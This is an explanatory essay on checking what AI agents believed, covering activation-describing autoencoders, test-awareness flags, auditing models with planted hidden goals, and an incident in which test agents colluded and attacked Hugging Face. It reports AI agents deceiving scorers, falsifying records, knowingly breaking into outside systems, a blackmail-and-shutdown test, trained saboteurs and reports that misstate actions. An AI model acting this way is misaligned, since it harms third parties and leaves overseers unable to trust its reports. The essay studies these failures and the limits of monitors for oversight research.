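A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average activation would score 0. A perfect one would score 1.

Suppose there were four activations of two numbers each: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it. The verbaliser describes the first, and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from that description. The squared error is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. If the other three have the same squared error, the FVE is 1 − 0.40/1 = 0.60.

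The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. At that level, the reconstructor could recover 60% to 80% of the variation between activations from the descriptions. FVE does not measure how many of the statements in the descriptions were true. The unrecovered 20% to 40% could also contain the detail that an investigator needs, since a small part of an activation can strongly affect what the model does next.

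Each autoencoder also reads only one layer, so it can miss information in other layers. When researchers used the method to look for a goal they had planted in a model, an autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle of the network detected the relevant concept, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

### A rhyme, a tool result and a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything more, the verbaliser's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They reconstructed both versions and used the difference to push the model's activation in the new direction:

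- Δ = *R*(edited description) − *R*(original description)
- new *h* = *h* + *α* · ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the strength *α* was high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The researchers reported a success rate of about 50%, because some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction, instead of shifting it, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

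In an experiment closer to an agent's ordinary work, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked the model to solve it by running code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A runtime log would show that the reply contradicted the tool's output, but not the reason for it.

The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool and relied on that figure afterwards. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, computed from the question, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean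 that the model had noticed the discrepancy, and found no sign that it had planned to mislead the user.

They then looked for cases where a model apparently suspects it is being tested but never writes so. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which Claude could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail him and mentioned no suspicion, but a description contained the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

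To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They flagged the transcript if a grading model classified any description as showing awareness of a test. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The table combines the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers.

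| Transcripts | Flagged for test awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Anthropic's internal sessions with its coding agent | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

In the destructive-action test, the model never stated its suspicion. Of 16 evaluations, ten had flags on more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model's text contained no sign of awareness. Someone who read only the text would have concluded that these tests were convincing.

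These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed anything. A transcript counts if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so a false alarm on one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model mentioned its suspicion in its own text, partly because 50 random tokens may not include the short passage where it does so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare sets of transcripts.

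### Invented details

The descriptions of the couplet also contained the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. The researchers found a substantial rate of such false claims, and training did not reduce it. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more often true than isolated ones.

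So a reader of these descriptions should look for repeated themes. This is a problem in the staging case, where the important detail is whether the agent knew it was working in production. The theme "database maintenance, deleting test data" would be correct both for an agent that had mistaken production for staging and for one that had noticed the database contained real customers and continued anyway.

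An investigator can easily catch a false claim about the text by checking the text, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way, and more of those might be made up. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. An agent can easily exceed that in an hour, so the investigator has to choose which parts of the transcript to examine.

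### Does a good reconstruction mean that the description is true?

In October 2026, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld raised a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. In their example, a description lists apologetic words that an activation tends to occur with, such as "sorry", and also gives the activation's purpose, which is to make bad news gentler. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the list of words alone. If so, deleting the stated purpose would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false one, as long as the new reconstruction was equally close to the original.

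They compare this to a witness whose description can be good enough for the police to pick a suspect out of a line-up without including anything about what the suspect did. In the staging example, the description might be "deletion over a connection named staging; the agent believes that nobody needs this data". The first half could earn a good score on its own, but the engineer would act on the second half.

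A mathematical argument supports them. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, considers a rule *σ* that rewrites every description, for example by exchanging "staging" and "production" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbaliser *V* applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it before reading:

- *R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

The reconstruction and every score that depends on it are unchanged, but an engineer who read the words literally would now believe the opposite of what the original description conveyed. So even the highest FVE cannot guarantee that a human reader will understand the description correctly.

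An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï reports, makes it harder to rely on a warm start in plain English to steer real training towards true descriptions. They gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible descriptions and compared it with a standard one. After training, the two had nearly the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70. A judging model found 0.7% of the first one's claims plausible, and even for the standard one the figure was only 7.6%.

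Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof, so they also checked each case study in some other way. The steering experiments are the best of these checks because they test how changing the model affects what it does. The rhyme experiment is good evidence that the activation at the line break affected the choice of rhyme. It is less clear that the activation contained a plan, because the edited description repeated the word "mouse" many times and may simply have made that word more likely.

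A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. Odd answers became more common, and more so than after steering in a random direction, even though the edit contained no odd numbers for the model to copy.

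The researchers conclude that the description captured a belief about the situation that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but suggest that the steering may have worked like adding "even numbers are penalised" to the prompt. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect in each case.

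One of these possibilities, a representation of the reward that guides the choice, comes close to being a belief if a belief is whatever makes an agent act as if something were true. Another, a simple leaning towards even numbers, seems unlikely, because the model always gave an odd number without the formula, and raising the reward made even answers more frequent. However, the result changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

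### A belief about being tested, or a prompt that looks artificial?

Šekrst and Geld's objection is strongest for test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no direct way to find out what the model believed, so they changed things that ought to affect the belief in three ways:

- They compared evaluations with real use, and found more flags on the evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from a pattern associated with being told about a test. Flags rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
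- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Flags fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Šekrst and Geld point out that a state tracking "this prompt looks artificial" would pass the same checks, because evaluations look more artificial than real requests and rewriting makes them look less so. A state tracking the usual layout of benchmarks would also pass, a problem researchers had already found with probes. Under the information principle, the state could mean any of these things. Steering the model's awareness up and down and checking the flags doesn't show which one is right either.

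The data contain a small hint of the problem. Both coding sessions that the method flagged were real conversations about designing evaluations, not tests of the model.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with prompts where they disagree:

| Prompt | If the state is a belief about being tested | If the state tracks an artificial look |
|---|---|---|
| Stilted and puzzle-like, but clearly from a real customer | Few flags | Many flags |
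| Natural, with a note saying that this is a test | Many flags | Few flags |

Someone running safety tests may not need to know whether a model believes it is being tested or has only detected that a prompt looks artificial. If the model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, its test results will be misleading either way. The distinction matters more for a record of one agent's reasons. Claude Mythos 5 released its malicious package after concluding that its surroundings were staged. A log entry that recorded only that the surroundings looked artificial would not explain why it went ahead, since a model could notice that and still believe the systems are real.

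### Do the descriptions add anything to the prompt?

An engineer who has the agent's context can read it herself or give it to another language model. A description of the agent's activations is useful to her only if it adds something to that context, and on some tasks it may not. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) removed the activations from several existing tests and gave the describing model the original prompt instead. The prompt was enough on some tests, which suggests that those tests don't require knowledge of the target's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably do well on most of their measures of quality.

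The transcript is also a much better source of facts about a conversation than a description of the model's activations. Denamganaï wrote short true statements about 96 conversations, then made false versions by changing one or two claims in each. A judging model picked the true statement almost perfectly when it had the transcript. When it had only the autoencoder's description of an activation from Qwen2.5-7B, it closed 12% of the gap between its score with an unrelated description and a perfect score. The figure was 26% for a similar model, Gemma-3-12B. The descriptions were good at identifying which conversation an activation came from but poor at conveying what was true in it.

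The more important test concerns whether a hint caused a model's answer, which no transcript shows. Denamganaï had the same models answer multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint such as a professor's opinion. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had caused the switch. For comparison, he gave the same hint in support of an answer the model had already chosen. In both cases, the transcript shows a hint followed by a matching answer, so only the run without the hint distinguishes them.

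A linear probe could partly tell these cases apart from the activations. Its AUC on two sets of questions was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, so they left out information that was in the activations. An activation oracle did no better when asked only to describe the text, though a direct question about the hint might have helped. The experiment covers two fairly small models and reads each at only one layer and one position.

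Results are better for information that training has put into a model. The secret words in the oracle tests never appeared in the text, but the oracles still found them far more often than chance. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to hide a word, and had the verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the prompt cannot have revealed the word.

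Descriptions have also led researchers to faults they did not know about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions included references to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before a plausible cue such as the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

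Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still see reasons to prefer a verbaliser's description of an activation to asking the model whether it is in a test. Asking can lead the model to infer something from its context that it had not already inferred, and a deceptive model might lie. The verbaliser receives only one activation, so it has less information to base inferences on, and its reward does not depend on protecting the target. But it is a full language model and can add its own inferences. Since it starts as a copy of the target, it may also share the target's habits in talking about itself.

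The staging engineer wants to know how the agent used the information in its context, which is the question that descriptions have answered worst. Production's address could not be read from the activations because it never entered the context. The logins did enter it, so a description that mentioned "recent customer activity" would show only that the model had processed those rows. She might do better with a probe trained on practice runs in which the name "staging" either did or did not cause a deletion. She could label those runs by repeating each one with a different name in place of "staging", much as Denamganaï labelled his by removing the hint.

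## How can a record produced by a model be checked?

When the engineer labels practice runs by changing the connection's name, the labels come from what the agent does. Most other records of an agent's beliefs come from a model. The agent writes its own task list, reasoning and self-reports, and a second model describes its activations. This leads to a circularity argument:

1. A record of what an agent believed comes from a model, which may be wrong or misleading.
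2. To check the record, an operator needs a second source of evidence about the same belief.
3. The second source is usually another model, because people cannot read activations directly and rarely have time to read every transcript.
4. Models learn from similar text by similar methods, so they tend to make similar mistakes.
5. If the two models agree, the operator cannot tell whether both are right or both are wrong in the same way.

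Suppose the staging agent had noticed the customers' logins and deleted the accounts anyway, but mentioned only "test accounts" in its reasoning. A second model reading the transcript would probably conclude that the agent had made an honest mistake, because the text suggests one. The agent's reasoning and the second model's review would then agree, and the engineer would be misled by both.

The argument fails if the second source is something other than a model, such as a database's own log or the agent's behaviour after somebody changes one fact. The argument is hardest to answer for beliefs that nobody can test by changing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that developers use activation readers to look for such beliefs, for example when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

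### How often models share errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They used 15 open models and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept:

- FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both. If the second model errs only where the first does, 5% are accepted by both, ten times as many.

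Choosing a checker from a different model family helped little. In one set of tests with probes, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker's own error rate also matters, and a less closely related model may be less accurate. But choosing the most accurate checker has a drawback too, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors.

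Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a second type of grading model made many of the same errors. The study could not establish whether the overlap came from similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human graders.

Reading activations doesn't remove the problem of correlated errors either. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as errors in the models' written answers (0.28 against 0.25). These tests covered facts about the world, and errors about an agent's beliefs could be more or less correlated.

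An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "this connection leads to staging" and "this connection leads somewhere other than staging". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But the check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. This would probably happen if both models had only the staging agent's context, because the connection's name would mislead them in the same way.

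### What a second clean record adds

Suppose an agent acts on a mistaken belief in 2% of its runs. Its record looks clean, with no sign of the mistake, in 60% of those runs and in 98% of the rest. The chance that a run with a clean record involved a mistaken belief is:

- (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.98) = 0.012 / 0.9724 ≈ 1.2%

The operator then obtains a second record that is as good as the first at revealing mistakes. The second record adds less if it tends to miss the same mistakes as the first. The table starts with 10,000 runs, 200 of which involve a mistaken belief.

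| Records that look clean | Mistaken runs left | Other runs left | Chance of a mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 120 | 9,604 | 1.2% |
| Two, independent | 72 | 9,412 | 0.8% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.3 | 86 | 9,470 | 0.9% |
| Two, the second fully dependent on the first | 120 | 9,604 | 1.2% |

An independent second record still leaves 72 mistaken runs undetected, because each record misses most of the mistakes. Evidence from outside the model can catch many more. If the operator looks up the database's address after one clean record, and this check misses one mistake in a hundred, about one of the 120 mistaken runs remains undetected.

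A suspicious record is more informative than a clean one. The first record looks suspicious in 80 of the 200 runs with a mistaken belief and in 196 of the other runs. A run with a suspicious record therefore has a 29% chance of involving a mistaken belief, which is high enough to justify having a person check it.

### Changing the record and rerunning the agent

If an agent relies on an entry in its record, changing that entry should change what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues tested checklists and receipts this way, and the engineer could do the same with the staging agent's notes.

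Karvonen and colleagues automated a similar procedure for prompts. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. The second model then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each one, it edits the prompt and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a random-number function and misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the program did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

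A model proposed this explanation, but it was tested with reruns. An investigating model that shares a blind spot with the model under study may never propose the right explanation, but it can't make a wrong edit change the behaviour. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, so an operator could afford one for every serious incident.

The results can still mislead, because an edit may change several things at once and some behaviour shifts for no clear reason. For example, small changes to a prompt can change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. An investigator therefore needs to compare the results with those of an edit that should make no difference.

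### Predicting behaviour in new cases

A good record of why an agent acted should help someone predict what it will do in a slightly different situation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested models' explanations of their own answers in this way. A model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

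- NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The predictors are also models, but the score depends on whether their predictions match what the first model actually did, so agreement among them does not raise it.

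Explanations therefore contain real information but can mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

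Activation readers have done worse on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The predictor could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that researchers can label. None of the three improved its predictions over the transcript alone for either of the two models studied. Results were similar with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

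The readers usually described the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This fits the earlier objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used the autoencoder to explain odd behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

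The two studies also disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations led to better predictions of their behaviour than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. They attribute this partly to self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and neither predicted its own changes better than the other model did when trained on the same data. Differences in the tasks or in the size of the models may explain the disagreement.

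A prediction helps the engineer only if the possible explanations of the deletion imply different behaviour. They do when the context includes a statement that the accounts belong to customers.

### Evidence the model did not write

Outside evidence can often establish what an agent did, as when Smyth and colleagues checked which files had reached the model. It can also rule out some claims about what an agent believed. For example, the engineer's journal ruled out the idea that the agent had read production's address and ignored it.

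An engineer who finds errors in the facts she can check has reason to doubt the rest of the record. Correct facts are weaker evidence for the record's claims about beliefs, because a model can copy such facts from the transcript.

The evidence must also be independent of whatever misled the agent, which rules out a deployment report that takes its names from the same faulty settings file.

### Models with a planted goal

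Researchers can also test a method on a model whose goal they planted themselves. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that exploited biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and hid this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four human teams then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective.

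An exercise with four teams and one model gives little evidence of how well the methods work in general, and the teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer. *AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent and uses 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model not to confess to it.

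The investigating agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if a grading model judged that any guess matched that behaviour. The agent could always use ordinary chat, and the researchers added one further tool at a time.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
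| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read activations. When no second model wrote the prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Success also varied by target model, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. Models in the hardest group had learned their behaviour from conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. No tool raised success on that group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

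Activation tools did help with some targets. In one group of models, ordinary chat exposed a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs, while using an activation oracle exposed it in 14. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles did not help predict ordinary behaviour, and they suggest a reason for the difference. Narrow training often leaves an unusual concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can spot it. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part mattered. The staging agent's error is of this second kind, so success on behaviours planted by training may overstate how well an activation reader would explain it.

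*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its own auditing process on five models. The company had trained three of them to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher, Sam Bowman, used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

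The automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single transcripts usually identified sabotage, but that evidence disappeared when the auditor combined thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An operator who sees only averages could therefore miss a clear statement of intent that the system has recorded. The test doesn't show whether the process would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

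### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, investigators had to interpret the records of agents whose goals nobody had planted. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

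Each exercise required an agent to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. Many exercises were impossible because that weakness did not give access to the flag. The agents soon worked out the flags another way. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

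This false belief explains much of what followed. The agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their behaviour is evidence that they held the belief they wrote down, because agents that expected nobody to read their transcripts would have had little reason to do any of this. Widespread agreement among the agents was much weaker evidence that the belief was true, because almost all of them were copies of two models and they passed the claim to one another in messages and handover notes.

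The investigators found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that they were doing something unintended. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The investigators found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise. One agent refused to join the attack. A few considered alerting a person, but none did.

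So the same record shows both a mistaken belief and a knowing violation. Telling the agents how OpenAI would score them might have removed their main reason to attack Hugging Face, but it would not have made them unwilling to cheat or break into another company's systems.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with full written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

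1. The model searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rated each example from 1 to 5.
2. Analysis agents read the highest-rated examples and a random sample, then wrote reports.
3. The three investigators checked selected passages themselves.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had to accept much of this work without checking it. Some of it was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

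The circularity argument applies here because about 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

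Outside evidence was more useful for establishing what had happened. The investigators could compare the transcripts with the message board's stored contents. They sampled 100 messages and had an analysis agent look in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found 93 of the actions and identified the likely sender of six more messages, which suggests that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents involved. The investigators also had to estimate when most actions took place. They checked 20 of these estimates against OpenAI's own records and found them accurate to within a few minutes.

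Agents falsified some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was small, but they could not rule out others. The model classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour as wanting information about the scorer, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, and could not rule out stronger ones. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover it.

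The investigators could not rerun the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. With that access, they could have restored an agent's context from just before it joined the attack, added a message saying that nobody would read its transcript, and counted how often it still attacked Hugging Face.

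## What should an operator be shown, and does it help?

Investigators can rerun an agent after an incident, but an operator supervising a live run has to decide immediately whether to stop it. She needs a short account of what the agent is doing, in terms she won't misread. Aviation has long experience with this problem, and pilots still misunderstand what an airliner's automation is doing even though the cockpit displays it.

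### Mode confusion in the cockpit

An airliner's automation has many modes. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, holds a chosen speed in one mode but leaves the speed to the pilot in another. A panel in front of the pilots displays the current modes as short labels. A mode error occurs when a pilot does something that would be right in one mode while the aircraft is in another.

Sarter and Woods (1993) collected their research on this problem in a NASA report. It includes a study of pilots' experiences in service and an experiment on how well pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that guides much of a flight. One of the papers is titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Designers had kept adding modes without giving pilots better ways to keep track of them. The automation can also change mode by itself, for instance when the plane reaches a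 chosen altitude, so pilots have to notice changes that nobody in the cockpit commanded.

In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence in *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*. The pilot selected a mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, the automation started a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD. The autothrottle doesn't control airspeed in that mode, but the pilot expected it to. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noted the mode change.

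The panel displayed the label HOLD, but a pilot who read it also had to know that it meant the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed, and the word could easily suggest the opposite. The NTSB lists several contributing factors, including fatigue, poor supervision and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

The label "staging" has the same weakness, because an engineer will assume the connection leads to a staging system. A display showing "deletions here affect live customers" would leave much less to interpret.

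### The three-level transparency model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, a guide to what an operator should know about an automated agent. It draws on the belief-desire-intention systems of the 1990s and on research into how pilots perceive a situation, understand it and anticipate what comes next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes the model's three levels. The last column applies them to the staging agent.

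| Level | What the operator learns | Just before the first deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goal, status and proposed action | Cleaning up staging; about to delete 500 of 1,240 accounts |
| 2 | Reasoning, including constraints and trade-offs | The accounts have no payments on record, so they are test accounts |
| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | No customer will notice; nobody has confirmed where the connection leads |

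The staging engineer could have read the first two levels without suspecting anything, but the last entry would have given her a reason to look up the address. The model doesn't require all three levels every time, and an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

### An experiment with unmanned vehicles

The best-known test of the model is an experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants played an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an automated agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent had not considered something, such as the commander's intentions or a new intelligence report. Participants received this information in messages,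 so they had enough information to catch the mistake.

Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third added statements of uncertainty, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. The table uses the results in Bhaskara's review, with the first row calculated from the reported improvements.

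| Display | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

There were five right recommendations for every three wrong ones, so at these rates participants chose correctly about 68%, 80% and 86% of the time. Showing reasons helped participants both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Almost all the benefit of showing uncertainty was in rejecting bad plans, which is the decision the staging engineer faced. Participants' workload and response times did not increase.

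Bhaskara reports that the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate. This limits how far the result applies to language models, because a model's stated reasons are not guaranteed to be accurate, and the uncertainty it reports may be a poor guide to whether it is right.

### Information that makes people less careful

More information can also make operators complacent. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an automated agent suggested route changes. In the first experiment, they saw information only about their current route. Giving them the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept a bad suggestion, but adding a further detail undid some of this benefit. In an example Bhaskara gives from this line of experiments, the agent reported dense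 fog, then added how old the report was. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, and operators who saw such details became more likely to go along with the agent.

In the second experiment, participants could also see information about the suggested route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. An operator who can see the situation directly may need an explanation less.

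Bhaskara's literature review covers five studies, including early reports of both these experiments. Showing reasons generally improved operators' performance. Adding predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further, and sometimes made it worse. Most of the studies that measured workload or response time found no change, and results for trust conflicted. Only one study tested operators' understanding of the situation. Their understanding improved when the display added predicted outcomes, but the advantage faded when it also added uncertainty. With so few studies, each using a different display, it isn't possible to tell from the review how much detail is too much.

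Operators may also dislike information that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated another display for unmanned vehicles, found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the display less usable even as operators performed better. A company that chose a display by asking operators which they preferred might therefore leave out information that improves their work.

### What users of language-model agents catch

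People who supervise language-model agents usually start with the agent's plan or its final report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers treating a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with tool calls in real coding sessions and found that the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had actually done. A developer who compares the report with the plan could therefore find that they match even though the agent did something else.

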